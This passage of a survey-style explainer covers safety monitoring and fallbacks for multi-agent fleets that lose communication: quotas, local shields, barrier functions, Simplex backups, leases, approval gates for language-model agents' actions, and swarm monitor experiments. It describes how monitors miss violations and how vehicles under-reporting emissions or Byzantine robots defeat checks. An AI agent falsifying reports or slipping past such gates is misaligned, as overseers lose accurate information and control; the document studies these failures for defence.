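To enforce the limit of 1,000 without messages, each of the four purchasing agents needs its own quota. If each may spend up to 250, the total cannot exceed 1,000, even if the network fails and every report is lost. But a local monitor must then refuse A's purchase of 300 even when B, C and D spend only 100 each and the total would have been 600.

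Unequal quotas only shift this problem from some agents to others. The four quotas can't add up to more than 1,000, or the agents could break the limit on a day when they all spent their full quotas. So if A and B each get 300, C and D must share the remaining 400.

A rough calculation shows how often quotas can block purchases unnecessarily. Assume that each agent independently wants to spend a random amount between 0 and 300 each day, with every amount equally likely. Their combined demand would exceed 1,000 on about 0.8% of days. But with quotas of 250, at least one agent would hit its quota on about 52% of days, and nearly all of these refusals would be unnecessary. Quotas look better when demand is steady and predictable, or when an overspend would do far more harm than a delayed purchase.

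An operator can reduce the waste by letting agents transfer unused quota while the network is working. D should first lower its own quota by 50 and then tell A to raise its quota by 50. If the message gets lost, the fleet has 50 less quota that day but stays within the limit. If A raised its quota first and D never learned of it, the quotas would add up to 1,050. A must also ignore duplicates of the message, or it could add the same 50 twice.

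### Obligations that other agents can rely on

A local shield can permit more actions if it does not have to allow for everything the other agents might do. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate this with a line of cars, each of which must stay between 0 and 200 metres behind the car in front. When two cars collide, both stop. A car in the middle cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it, and once hit it can no longer control its distance to the car in front. If its shield has to allow for such a collision, no action is guaranteed to be safe, so no local shield exists.

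Brorholt and colleagues solve this by building the shields in order, starting from the back. The rearmost car's shield guarantees that the car never hits the one in front. The next car's shield is built on the assumption that this guarantee holds, and it provides the same guarantee to the car ahead of it, and so on up the line. They prove that the shields together keep the whole line safe without the cars exchanging messages on the road. The fixed order prevents circular reasoning, in which each of two cars counts as safe only because the other will brake.

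This approach also takes far less time to compute. For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local version 3 seconds. At the original 200 metres, a local shield took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for every controlled car in a line of ten. Someone still has to find suitable guarantees for each new problem, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art".

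Adalat and colleagues remove the need for a fixed order. In their design, a *contract* gives each agent an obligation, and each agent's shield may rely on all the others' obligations. A program checks the whole contract at once, before the agents start work:

1. It confirms that the fleet-wide rule holds whenever every agent meets its obligation.
2. It lists every situation the team could be in, and removes those in which an agent has already broken its obligation.
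3. It looks for situations in which no choice of permitted actions, one set per agent, is certain to keep the team within the list. It removes these and repeats the search until nothing more drops out.
4. It accepts the contract if the team's starting situation is still on the list.

Reasoning forward in time removes the circularity. If all the obligations hold now, the permitted actions ensure that they all hold at the next step. Adalat and colleagues prove that the fleet-wide rule then holds throughout the run, as long as every agent chooses from its permitted set. If each agent can work out that set from what it observes, the agents don't need to exchange messages during the run.

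In one of their test problems, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. The rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the others might step off their plates at any time, the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways. A contract that obliges them to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal lets the runner through.

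Adalat and colleagues tested contracts on six problems. In two of them, a warehouse and a route-planning puzzle, no set of ordinary local shields could enforce the rule, but the program found valid contracts. In the problem with the doors, ordinary local shields enforced the rule only by holding the runner back from the doorways. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary local shields, and nearly as much as a team under central control. The search can be laborious. For a line of cars, the program considered 12,001 candidate contracts and accepted 22. All six problems involved only two or three controlled agents, so the results don't show whether the search would be practical for a large fleet.

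The limit in the bridge example still applies under contracts. A contract that obliges robot 2 to wait lets robot 1 cross, but robot 2 still yields every time. Contracts do let the operator choose which robot yields, and a learning program can try several valid contracts and keep the one under which the team does best. The agents must agree on which contract is in force and may change it only between runs, so they need some communication, but the operator can choose when it happens.

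The greater freedom also makes the runner depend on the door-holding robot. That robot's shield can stop it from choosing to leave its plate, but not from being pushed off. If it is pushed off, the runner may be trapped behind a closed door even though its own shield worked correctly. A runner whose shield relied on no other robot would have been safe but would never have reached the goal.

### Agents that see only part of their surroundings

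A local shield can also use only what its agent observes. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, build shields with memory for robots that cannot exchange messages. Each shield keeps a list of all the situations the team could be in, given what its own robot has observed so far, and permits only actions that are safe in every one. If no action is safe in all of them, the shield fails and has no action to offer.

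Memory can make up for much missing information. In one example, two robots see nothing but start from known positions. Their shields follow a three-step plan, and both robots reach their targets without colliding. This works only if both carry out each step on time, since neither could detect that the other was late.

Yang and Yoshida also ran tests on small grids in which the robots chose at random among their permitted moves. They compared a strict shield, which often makes robots stay where they are, with a permissive one that allows as many moves as their method can justify. These are some of the results for a grid of 16 cells, nine of them blocked:

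| Robots | Shield | Cells each robot can see in each direction | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the shield failed | Runs in which all robots reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | – | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | strict | 2 | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | permissive | 2 | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | permissive | 1 | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | permissive | 0 | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | none | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
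| 3 | permissive | 2 | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | permissive | 1 | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

No shielded robots collided, but in 41.4% of runs with three robots that could each see one cell away, the permissive shield reached a point where it had no action left that it could guarantee was safe. A real robot would still have to do something at that point, so its designers would again have to choose between failing open and failing closed. Standing still is not always safe, because another robot may move into the same cell. Letting each robot see one cell further cut the failure rate to 2.2%. For a fleet that expects to lose its network, sensors that let agents observe each other directly may therefore help more than a better radio.

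### Sharing the duty to avoid a collision

Collision avoidance is easier to split than a spending limit because it concerns only agents that are close to each other. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a team as safe exactly when every agent's neighbourhood is safe, and assumes that nothing beyond a set radius affects an agent's safety. The purchasing agents have no such neighbourhoods, since any one of them can use up the budget they all share.

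A common method for moving robots is the *control barrier function*, a number *h* that is zero or positive when the robots are safe and negative when they are not. For two robots, *h* can be the distance between them minus the smallest distance allowed. *Risk-aware Safe Control for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via Dynamic Responsibility Allocation* (2023) gives the usual condition on how *h* may change:

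d*h*/d*t* + *γh* ≥ 0

Here *γ* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition lets *h* shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero, so robots that start safe stay safe.

Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the speeds at which the two robots move towards each other. The distance between them shrinks at *u*₁ + *u*₂, so the condition becomes *u*₁ + *u*₂ ≤ *γh*. To split it, each robot takes half:

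*u*₁ ≤ *γh*/2 and *u*₂ ≤ *γh*/2

If each robot obeys its own half, the two inequalities add up to the joint condition. For example, suppose the minimum allowed distance is 2 metres and *γ* is 1 per second. When the robots are 6 metres apart, *h* is 4, so each may approach at up to 2 metres per second. When they are 3 metres apart, *h* is 1, so each may approach at up to only 0.5 metres per second.

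These halves are also quotas, and they are wasteful in the same way, since robot 1 may not use robot 2's half even when robot 2 is parked. But both robots can measure the distance between them without exchanging messages, so each robot's quota adjusts continuously to what the other has done. The purchasing agents' quotas can't adjust this way because none of the agents can see how much of the budget is left. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021) proves more generally that a whole team is safe without a central controller if every agent satisfies its own barrier condition.

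The guarantee fails if a neighbour does not cooperate. Suppose the robots are 6 metres apart and robot 2 drives at robot 1 at 3 metres per second, ignoring its limit of 2. Robot 1's half of the rule still lets it approach at 2 metres per second, so the gap closes at 5 metres per second when the joint condition allows only 4. If robot 1 keeps moving at its own limit as that limit falls, the two break the minimum distance after about one second. Robot 1 has obeyed its local rule throughout, so a local monitor that checked only this rule would report no violation by robot 1.

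To stay safe, robot 1 has to meet the whole safety requirement by itself. Its limit becomes *u*₁ ≤ *γh* − *u*₂, so it must measure robot 2's approach speed as well as its distance. When the robots are 6 metres apart, robot 1 can approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 5 metres it must stop, and at 3 metres it must back away at 2 metres per second. At the minimum distance it must retreat as fast as robot 2 advances.

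A robot could treat every neighbour this way from the start, but it would give way to robots that were going to give way themselves, and in a crowd it might have nowhere left to go. It could instead begin with an equal split and take on more when a neighbour fails to do its part, if it detects the failure early enough to react. Onboard collision avoidance systems in aircraft face a similar problem when the other aircraft does not respond.

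Real robots also cannot change speed instantly. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, therefore build acceleration limits into their constraints, which change each robot's intended movement as little as possible. In their distributed version, each robot estimates the missing parameters of neighbours whose dynamics it does not know. They tested the approach in simulation and on four real robots of two types. These estimates cannot make up for a lack of speed or space. If robot 2 is faster than robot 1 and keeps chasing it, no rule that controls only robot 1 can guarantee the minimum distance in open space.

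## Fallbacks that keep agents safe after the link is lost

An agent that follows its own quota or local shield can carry on when the network fails. Agents that depend on permissions, plans or signals from elsewhere need a fallback, which is a behaviour they switch to when they lose their normal supervision. A fallback helps only if the agent can still reach it from wherever it is when the link fails, so designers have to restrict what the agent does while the link is still working.

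### A simple backup behind a complex controller

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An alarm sounded in the cockpit, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. The radio worked and the instructor knew what was wrong, but the student could not respond. An automatic onboard system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

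Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use this rescue to introduce runtime assurance in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches a main controller that engineers have not fully verified, and a backup takes over when safety requires it. The main controller can be a person, as in this rescue, or a neural network.

The classic fallback design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A complex controller does the work, a simple, trusted controller serves as its backup, and a switch selects which one is in control. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture based on Sha's slides, describes the complex controller as better at the job but less reliable than the simple one. The safety argument depends on the backup and the switch, so engineers can change the complex controller without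 redoing that argument.

The switch has to act while the backup can still save the system. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes *admissible* states, which break no safety limit, from *recoverable* states, from which the backup can keep the system within those limits indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but not recoverable because no brakes could stop it in time.

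A robot that approaches a wall at speed *v* and brakes at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 4 metres per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 4 metres. Switching to the backup 3 metres from the wall is therefore too late, even if the backup brakes perfectly.

The switch also needs a margin, because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every half-second, the robot covers up to 2 metres between checks, so the backup must take over at any check where the robot is less than 6 metres from the wall. If the robot also needs regular messages from the centre to confirm that the way is clear, and waits one second before treating silence as a failure, it travels another 4 metres, so the backup must take over at 10 metres instead.

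A backup controller that is certain to bring the system back to safety eventually may still be too slow. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, point out that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no real-time deadline for correcting the system's course.

Switching too early is also a problem, since the backup performs worse. For complicated machines, engineers can often prove recovery for only a small part of the recoverable region, so the switch triggers in many situations that were fine. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes this problem for switching rules that engineers compute in advance.

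An alternative is to simulate the backup from the current state many times a second and check that it reaches a condition the system can stay in. Hobbs and colleagues list parked cars, aircraft flying in circles and spacecraft on safe orbits as examples. The simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove the need to prove the backup safe in advance. They check its commands at run time instead, and prove that the whole system is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. Checking at run time allows more kinds of backup to be used, but it still requires an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

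### Plans that end in a safe hold

With several vehicles, one vehicle's emergency stop may put it in another's path. Bekris, Grady and colleagues (2012), in *Safe Distributed Motion Coordination for Second-Order Systems with Different Planning Cycles*, solve this by having robots agree on their emergency manoeuvres before they need them. There is no central planner. Each robot plans in cycles of a few seconds:

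1. While it follows its current path, it computes several candidate paths for the next cycle.
2. It adds a holding manoeuvre to the end of each candidate. A car brakes to a stop, and an aircraft circles.
3. It discards any candidate that could conflict, including its hold, with the paths and holds that its neighbours have announced.
4. It sends its chosen path and hold to all its neighbours and waits for them to acknowledge.
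5. If every acknowledgement arrives in time, it follows the new path. Otherwise it carries out the hold at the end of its current path.

The hold in step 5 needs no further messages, because the neighbours have already planned around it. A lost message can therefore delay a robot but cannot make it collide. Bekris and colleagues prove this by showing that if all paths and holds are compatible in one cycle, they will still be compatible in the next, whatever each robot does.

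The proof needs a safe start, so two robots that come into radio range must still have room to stop. Let *E* be the radio range, *S* the robots' diameter and *δ* the longest planning cycle. Each robot may use up half the distance between them. It may travel for one full cycle before it makes contact and another while it decides what to do, and then it has to brake:

2*vδ* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ (*E* − *S*)/2

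A robot 10 metres in diameter, with a radio range of 300 metres and brakes that slow it at 7.5 metres per second squared, may drive at about 13 metres per second if it plans every 5 seconds. If it plans every second, it may drive at about 34 metres per second. A fleet can therefore drive faster by planning more often as well as by using better radios.

In simulations, groups of up to 32 cars had no collisions when they used holds. Without holds, groups of 4, 8 and 16 cars never got through a crossroads safely in ten attempts each. The cars could stop within 16 seconds, but the aircraft needed up to 70 seconds to settle into a circle. The aircraft were safe only after Bekris and colleagues raised the radio range from 300 metres to 1,000, the full width of the map. Groups of up to eight aircraft then had no collisions, but many runs timed out before every aircraft had reached its goal.

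The method also assumes that robots follow their paths exactly and that two robots can exchange messages at least once when they first meet, so a fleet whose radios are already jammed gets no guarantee. Robots may block each other indefinitely, and an aircraft that holds by circling will eventually run out of fuel. A hold can also be safe for the vehicle but harm others, as happened when robotaxis stopped in San Francisco's streets.

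### Leases

A hold determines what the cut-off agent does, but the centre still has to decide when it can give that agent's permission to another agent. If a robot that was allowed to use a one-lane bridge stops responding, it may have broken down, or it may be driving onto the bridge with a failed radio.

A lease, which expires unless the centre renews it, lets both sides work this out without communicating. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. A computer with a 10-second lease could read its copy during that time without asking the server, and the server delayed any change to the file until each leaseholder had approved the change or its lease had expired.

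Take a 30-second lease on the bridge, with clocks that may disagree by up to 1 second:

1. At 12:00:00 the centre gives robot 1 sole use of the bridge until 12:00:30. Normally, robot 1 would renew the lease every 10 seconds, and each renewal would extend it to 30 seconds from then.
2. At 12:00:01 the link fails, so no renewal arrives.
3. Robot 1 may use the bridge until its own clock shows 12:00:30, and must be off it by then. It therefore drives on only if it has enough time left to get across.
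4. The centre waits until its clock shows 12:00:31, and then gives the bridge to robot 2.

The extra second is there in case robot 1's clock is one second behind the centre's. If the centre reassigned the bridge at 12:00:30 by its own clock, robot 1's clock would still show 12:00:29, and both robots could be on the bridge for a second.

Gray and Cheriton instead apply the margin at the holder, which gives up its permission early so that the server need not wait beyond the agreed term. If the grant takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the margin is 1 second, robot 1 can use the bridge for 30 − 0.2 − 1 = 28.8 seconds. Either method works, as long as one side allows for the clock error. A slow clock at the agent or a fast one at the centre is dangerous, while the opposite errors only waste time.

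A centre that restarts after a crash must also honour leases it no longer has on record. Gray and Cheriton's simplest solution is for the centre to store only the longest term it ever grants and wait that long after restarting before it changes anything. They contrast leases with the Andrew file system, whose server went ahead with changes when it lost contact with a computer, so that computer could go on using an outdated file for up to ten minutes.

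The length of the lease determines how long a cut-off agent can keep acting on an old permission and how often a brief dropout stops it for no good reason. Suppose that, out of every 100 dropouts, 90 last 5 seconds, nine last a minute and one lasts ten minutes, and that agents renew after a third of the term:

| Lease | Longest the centre must wait to reassign | Average stops per 100 dropouts | Renewals per second for 1,000 agents |
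|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 7 seconds | 55 | 500 |
| 30 seconds | 31 seconds | 10 | 100 |
| 5 minutes | 301 seconds | 1 | 10 |

With these dropouts, 30 seconds looks like a good compromise for the bridge. Gray and Cheriton also found that short leases give most of the benefit. On a record of real file use, a 10-second lease cut checking traffic by 90% compared with no lease, and longer leases cut it little further. But an agent that can place 50 orders in 30 seconds may need a much shorter lease, or one that also limits its spending.

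An expired lease alone is not enough to reassign a budget, because the money may already be spent, whereas the bridge is free again once robot 1 has left it. Suppose the four purchasing agents have spent 850 of their 1,000 and the centre leases the last 150 to D, whose link then fails. After 31 seconds D will not spend any more, but it may already have spent the 150. The centre cannot safely offer the money to C until D reconnects or the supplier confirms what D bought.

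Leases also depend on honest agents. Gray and Cheriton exclude Byzantine faults, and an agent that ignores the expiry time will keep operating after its lease ends. If the centre fails, every lease in the fleet runs out within one term, and the rush to renew can overload the centre when it returns, as happened after leases expired in an AWS outage.

### Car platoons that lose their radio messages

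Sometimes an agent can carry on with less information instead of stopping. *Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues, 2015) studies cars that follow each other closely. Each car uses radar to measure the distance and relative speed of the car in front, and receives that car's intended acceleration by radio. The radio message lets it brake almost as soon as the car in front does, before the gap has visibly changed.

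When the messages stop, the car estimates the missing acceleration from its own sensors. The estimate is later and less accurate than the message, so the car needs a larger gap. Ploeg and colleagues calculated the smallest gap at which the platoon is *string stable*, meaning that a disturbance such as a tap on the brakes does not grow as it passes from car to car. They express it as the time the car takes to cover the gap:

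| Mode | Information about the acceleration of the car in front | Smallest time gap | Distance at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | radio message | 0.25 seconds | 6 metres |
| Degraded | estimate from own sensors | 1.23 seconds | 31 metres |
| No communication, no estimate | none | 3.16 seconds | 79 metres |

The last figure follows from their model, in which a car corrects each metre of error in the gap with 0.2 metres per second squared of acceleration. Without any information about acceleration, slow disturbances grow unless the time gap is at least √(2/0.2) = 3.16 seconds. The estimate therefore shortens each car's gap by about 48 metres. In simulations and road experiments, cars with the estimate damped disturbances noticeably better than cars without it.

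These gaps prevent disturbances from growing, but they don't guarantee that cars never collide. A car that loses its messages at 6 metres also needs time to open the gap to 31 metres. If it drops back at 2 metres per second, it will be too close for its new mode for about 12 seconds. So the designers have to make sure that the car is in the recoverable region even at 6 metres, meaning that it could survive hard braking by the car in front just after the link fails.

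### Software agents

The degraded mode works because radar can detect a braking car. Agent A can't detect a purchase by agent D on its own, so software agents usually need a different kind of fallback. Researchers have proposed several based on Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for physical systems with learned parts because complete verification is not yet possible. *GURU* (2026) applies it to a hierarchy of AI agents for engineering and operations. The agents propose, established tools such as validated solvers serve as the backup, and a rules engine chooses between them. This seems sensible because the tools predate the agents and engineers already trust them.

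Many software actions, however, have no equivalent of a braking distance. An agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong customer goes from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one as soon as it presses send. The switch must therefore hold such an action until it has checked it. Some designers can create a braking distance, for example by delaying each email for a minute or by making orders cancellable until the evening.

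Stopping halfway can also be worse than finishing or never starting. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database, deleting each old record as it goes, and its lease expires when it is half done. Neither database is now complete. If the agent had copied everything first and left the old database in use until a single final switch, stopping before the switch would only have delayed the migration.

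*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a framework that checks whether a high-level command leaves a vehicle able to complete the rest of its journey, given its remaining checkpoints and budget. Earlier work focused mainly on immediate dangers such as collisions. Similarly, a software agent could start a task only if its lease leaves enough time to finish or undo it.

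Leases carry over well from robots to software agents, and can even be stronger there. If a supplier accepts orders only with a digital credential that expires after 30 seconds, the supplier's system enforces the lease, and a purchasing agent that ignores the time limit has its orders rejected. The supplier must be able to check the expiry without contacting the failed centre. The expiry prevents only new orders, so someone still has to deal with the ones already placed.

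A car's backup system can brake, but no simple, verified program can take over a negotiation or a half-written piece of software from an AI agent. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to adapt such safety designs as an open question for language-model agents, whose failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored instructions rather than from broken hardware or explicit logic errors.

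The obvious fallback is to do nothing, which is fine when the work can wait. For a hospital's purchasing agent, a better fallback might be a simple program that reorders essential medicines from a fixed list. A second copy of the same language model would be a poor backup because copies tend to fail together.

The switch also has to recognise an unsafe action, and judging a proposed change to a computer system is much harder than checking the distance to a wall. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that holds AI agents' proposed changes to cloud infrastructure until they pass an approval procedure. The gate enforces the procedure, but the judgement of whether a change is safe remains probabilistic. If a fleet proposed 200 harmful changes a day and the gate missed 1% of them, two would get through daily. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models' advice in industry,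 also separates an untrusted proposer from an independent evaluator, but without the formal guarantees of Simplex.

Operators also want to replace the model behind a gate without redoing the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such gates violates the conditions that justify doing so. As a hypothetical example, engineers might measure a gate's error rate on one model's proposals, then switch to a model whose mistakes the gate is worse at catching.

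*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of enforcement can be adequate for language-model agents, because nobody can list all their possible failures in advance. This is a good reason to distrust a gate that checks for known kinds of failure. It is a weaker objection to a gate that permits only listed actions, such as orders placed with approved suppliers below a fixed price. The designers of such a gate don't need to anticipate how the agent will fail, but the gate will also block useful actions they didn't think to list.

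## Experiments with robot swarms

The proofs about missing reports establish what a monitor can guarantee. In two 2026 studies, Kekatos and colleagues used a small simulated swarm to measure how badly an ordinary monitor does without the safeguards those proofs require.

### Four vehicles and three fleet-wide rules

The swarm consisted of three aircraft and one ground vehicle on a surveillance mission. On each vehicle, a language model chose the tasks and a conventional controller did the flying or driving. Three fleet-wide rules applied:

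- The vehicles must not between them collect all four parts of a restricted set of information about one site without approval.
- Their combined radio emissions must stay under a cap.
- No vehicle may enter a sensitive zone without prior authorisation.

In the test mission, each vehicle did only what its own local monitor permitted, but together the vehicles broke all three rules. Kekatos and colleagues ran the mission once without faults, once with one report missing, and once with one vehicle jammed so that nothing it sent arrived, for a total of nine violations to detect. They compared local monitors alone, a layered monitor, and a "best-effort" central monitor, which judged whatever reports arrived and could not tell that others were missing.

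| Monitoring | Found, no fault | Found, one report missing | Found, one vehicle jammed | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local monitors only | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Best-effort central monitor | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Layered monitor | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 (1 "unknown") | 1 of 3 (2 "unknown") | 0 |

The local monitors' score follows from the design of the test, which counted the fleet as cleared whenever every local monitor's check passed. The other two rows are more informative. The layered and central monitors both found six of the nine violations, and the layered monitor did better only because it reported "unknown" for the other three. A central monitor that tracked missing evidence in the same way would probably have done just as well, so the result does not show that layers are better than a single centre.

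The layers also mattered in a separate test with six vehicles in two groups. When one vehicle's report went missing, its group coordinator sent the partial findings to the fleet-wide monitor, labeled as incomplete, and the monitor returned "unknown". A fleet-wide monitor that did not take this label into account gave a false all-clear.

The pattern held for other kinds of rules. Kekatos and colleagues added missions with a cap on the total data sent, a limit on how many vehicles could be in one zone, and a forbidden sequence of steps spread over several vehicles. Across all four missions, the local monitors gave 18 false all-clears, the central monitor nine, and the layered monitor none. The monitors raised no false alarms in seven legitimate missions that resembled the violations, such as one in which the vehicles collected three of the four parts and then stopped.

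### Removing one safeguard at a time

The layered monitor uses gaps in each vehicle's report numbers to detect missing reports, and its own clock to detect when a vehicle has stopped reporting. An operator needs both checks. Without the gap check, the monitor gave one false all-clear in the run with the missing report and none in the run with the jammed vehicle. Without the clock, it gave none in the run with the missing report and two in the run with the jammed vehicle.

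The waiting time also mattered. In 300 simulated missions with irregular delays, a two-second wait wrongly flagged a vehicle as silent about 2.9 times per mission. A five-second wait cut this to about 0.5 and still revealed jamming within about four seconds, because a vehicle's last message usually comes shortly before the jamming. A ten-second wait raised no false flags but took about nine seconds to reveal jamming. In a fleet that fails closed, each false flag could mean an unnecessary stop.

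In the second study, Kekatos and colleagues tested what happens when a vehicle leaves. Each of four vehicles was responsible for one sector. One of them either left, so that nobody covered its sector, or carried on observing while its link was jammed. A monitor that took its list of members from a separate configuration had to guess which had happened:

- When it assumed that a silent vehicle had left, it gave 24 false all-clears, one at every scored check in the missions where the vehicle really had left. It apparently stopped expecting anyone to cover the sector.
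- When it assumed that a silent vehicle was still a member, it gave no false all-clears but answered "unknown" at 27 checks where the departure had already settled the question.
- When departing vehicles sent numbered departure records, it decided all 24 checks correctly, and it still answered "unknown" for a jammed vehicle.

Kekatos and colleagues then destroyed a group coordinator, along with the reports it had not yet forwarded, at six points in the mission. They varied which part of the system numbered the reports and whether the monitor dated its verdicts to the present or to the latest time for which it had complete evidence.

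| Who numbers the reports | Verdict dated to | Runs with a false all-clear | Checks for which the loss stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | the present | 6 of 6 | 22 |
| Vehicle | the present | 6 of 6 | 7 |
| Vehicle | latest complete evidence | 0 of 6 | 0 |

When the coordinator did the numbering, the loss stayed hidden for the rest of the mission. The test also showed that numbering by the vehicles was not sufficient, contrary to an earlier version of the researchers' theory. Dating the verdicts solved the problem, but they then lagged about four checks behind the present.

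None of the runs in the table ended with a definite verdict, because the vehicles deleted each report once the coordinator confirmed receipt. When the vehicles kept their reports until the fleet-wide monitor confirmed them, every run ended with one. The researchers repeated the main comparison in real messaging software by killing a coordinator process. The version with dated verdicts again gave no false all-clears, while the other versions gave them in four to six out of six runs.

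### The price of avoiding false all-clears

A jammed or crowded radio channel may not carry every report. Kekatos and colleagues therefore cut the traffic in stages. Each vehicle could send reports of its actions, at 96 bytes each, and a 24-byte beacon with its highest report number. These are some of the results, combined over runs without faults, with a missing report and with a jammed vehicle:

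| What each vehicle sent | Bytes per vehicle per period | False all-clears | "Unknown" verdicts | Violation ever detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports and the beacon | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 | yes |
| Half the reports and the beacon | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 | no |
| The beacon only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 | no |
| All reports, no beacon | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 | yes |
| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 | no |

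Avoiding false all-clears took little traffic. The beacon made up less than 7% of full traffic, and leaving it out led to 25 false all-clears. Its share shrinks as vehicles send more reports, to under 2% at 16 reports per period. Detecting violations took much more traffic, because the monitor had to receive the reports themselves. When only half of them were sent, it detected no violations, because the rule concerned a combination of four parts and the sample always lacked at least one.

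For some rules, a designer could improve on this by adding a short summary to each beacon. If each purchasing agent also included its running total for the day in its beacon, the centre could check the shared limit of 1,000 without receiving every purchase report. This works because the total is a single number, but a rule about the order of many events can't be checked from such a short summary.

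The monitors were fast enough. On real messaging software, they typically reached a verdict 3.7 milliseconds after an event, or 42 milliseconds when the link dropped 10% of messages and they had to be resent. Checking the rules for a synthetic swarm of 1,000 vehicles took less than 2 milliseconds.

These tests are good evidence that each safeguard works, but they don't give error rates for real fleets. The swarm had only four vehicles, all simulated, and the tests of departures, destroyed coordinators and reduced traffic used simulated timing. The researchers also knew the rules in advance and used the same rule-checking code to work out the correct answers, so the tests could not have revealed a badly written rule. The faults could silence a vehicle, but the vehicles almost never sent false information.

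### Discarding extreme values

The exception was one exploratory test in the first study, in which the vehicles under-reported their emissions, giving a total of 800 bytes against a cap of 900. An independent radio receiver measured the true total of 1,200 bytes, and Kekatos and colleagues' monitor reported the violation and identified the vehicles responsible. When the researchers jammed the receiver, the monitor returned "unknown".

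Without an independent instrument, a swarm has only its members' reports to rely on. Researchers often study this with tasks in which every robot measures the same quantity, such as the average radiation in an area, and the swarm must agree on one figure without a central coordinator. In the simplest method, each robot repeatedly averages its own value with its neighbours' values. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020), in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, point out that a single robot can defeat this method by never changing its value, because all the others end up agreeing with it.

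A standard defence is an algorithm called W-MSR, which makes each robot ignore the most extreme values it receives. The designer chooses a number *F* of faulty robots to tolerate. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) gives the steps:

1. The robot collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the *F* largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
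3. It does the same with the smallest of the values below its own.

It then averages the remaining values with its own. Suppose a robot has measured 25, its neighbours send 24, 26, 27 and 0, and *F* is 1. The robot discards 27 and 0 and averages 24, 25 and 26, which gives 25. A plain average of all five values would be 20.4. But if two neighbours send false values and the robot receives 24, 26, 0 and 0, it discards 26 and only one of the zeros, and its new value falls to about 16.

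Strobel and colleagues describe this as one of two ways W-MSR fails. It fails when more than *F* robots are faulty, or when one robot poses as many. The second case, called a Sybil attack, makes any count of faulty robots meaningless unless something stops robots from inventing identities.

W-MSR can also fail when every robot is honest. Suppose a swarm consists of two groups, and each robot has many neighbours in its own group but only *F* in the other. One group starts at 0 and the other at 100. Each robot discards the *F* values from the other group as extreme, so the groups never agree. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) therefore notes that a well-connected network is not enough. The links must also be spread so that, roughly speaking, no two groups can each ignore all values from outside. Checking this condition is hard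 for large networks, and moving robots constantly change their links. A swarm that has just lost many links may therefore also lose the protection of W-MSR.

Outlier rejection also depends on the robots measuring the same thing. It would not help the purchasing agents, because they spend different amounts. If D reports 100 instead of 200, its figure is the lowest of the four, but it could easily be true.

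### Making false reports expensive

Another approach is to make robots pay in tokens for unreliable reports. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) gave a swarm a blockchain, a shared record that every robot keeps a copy of and no single robot can secretly alter. The robots drove around an arena and estimated what share of the floor tiles was white.

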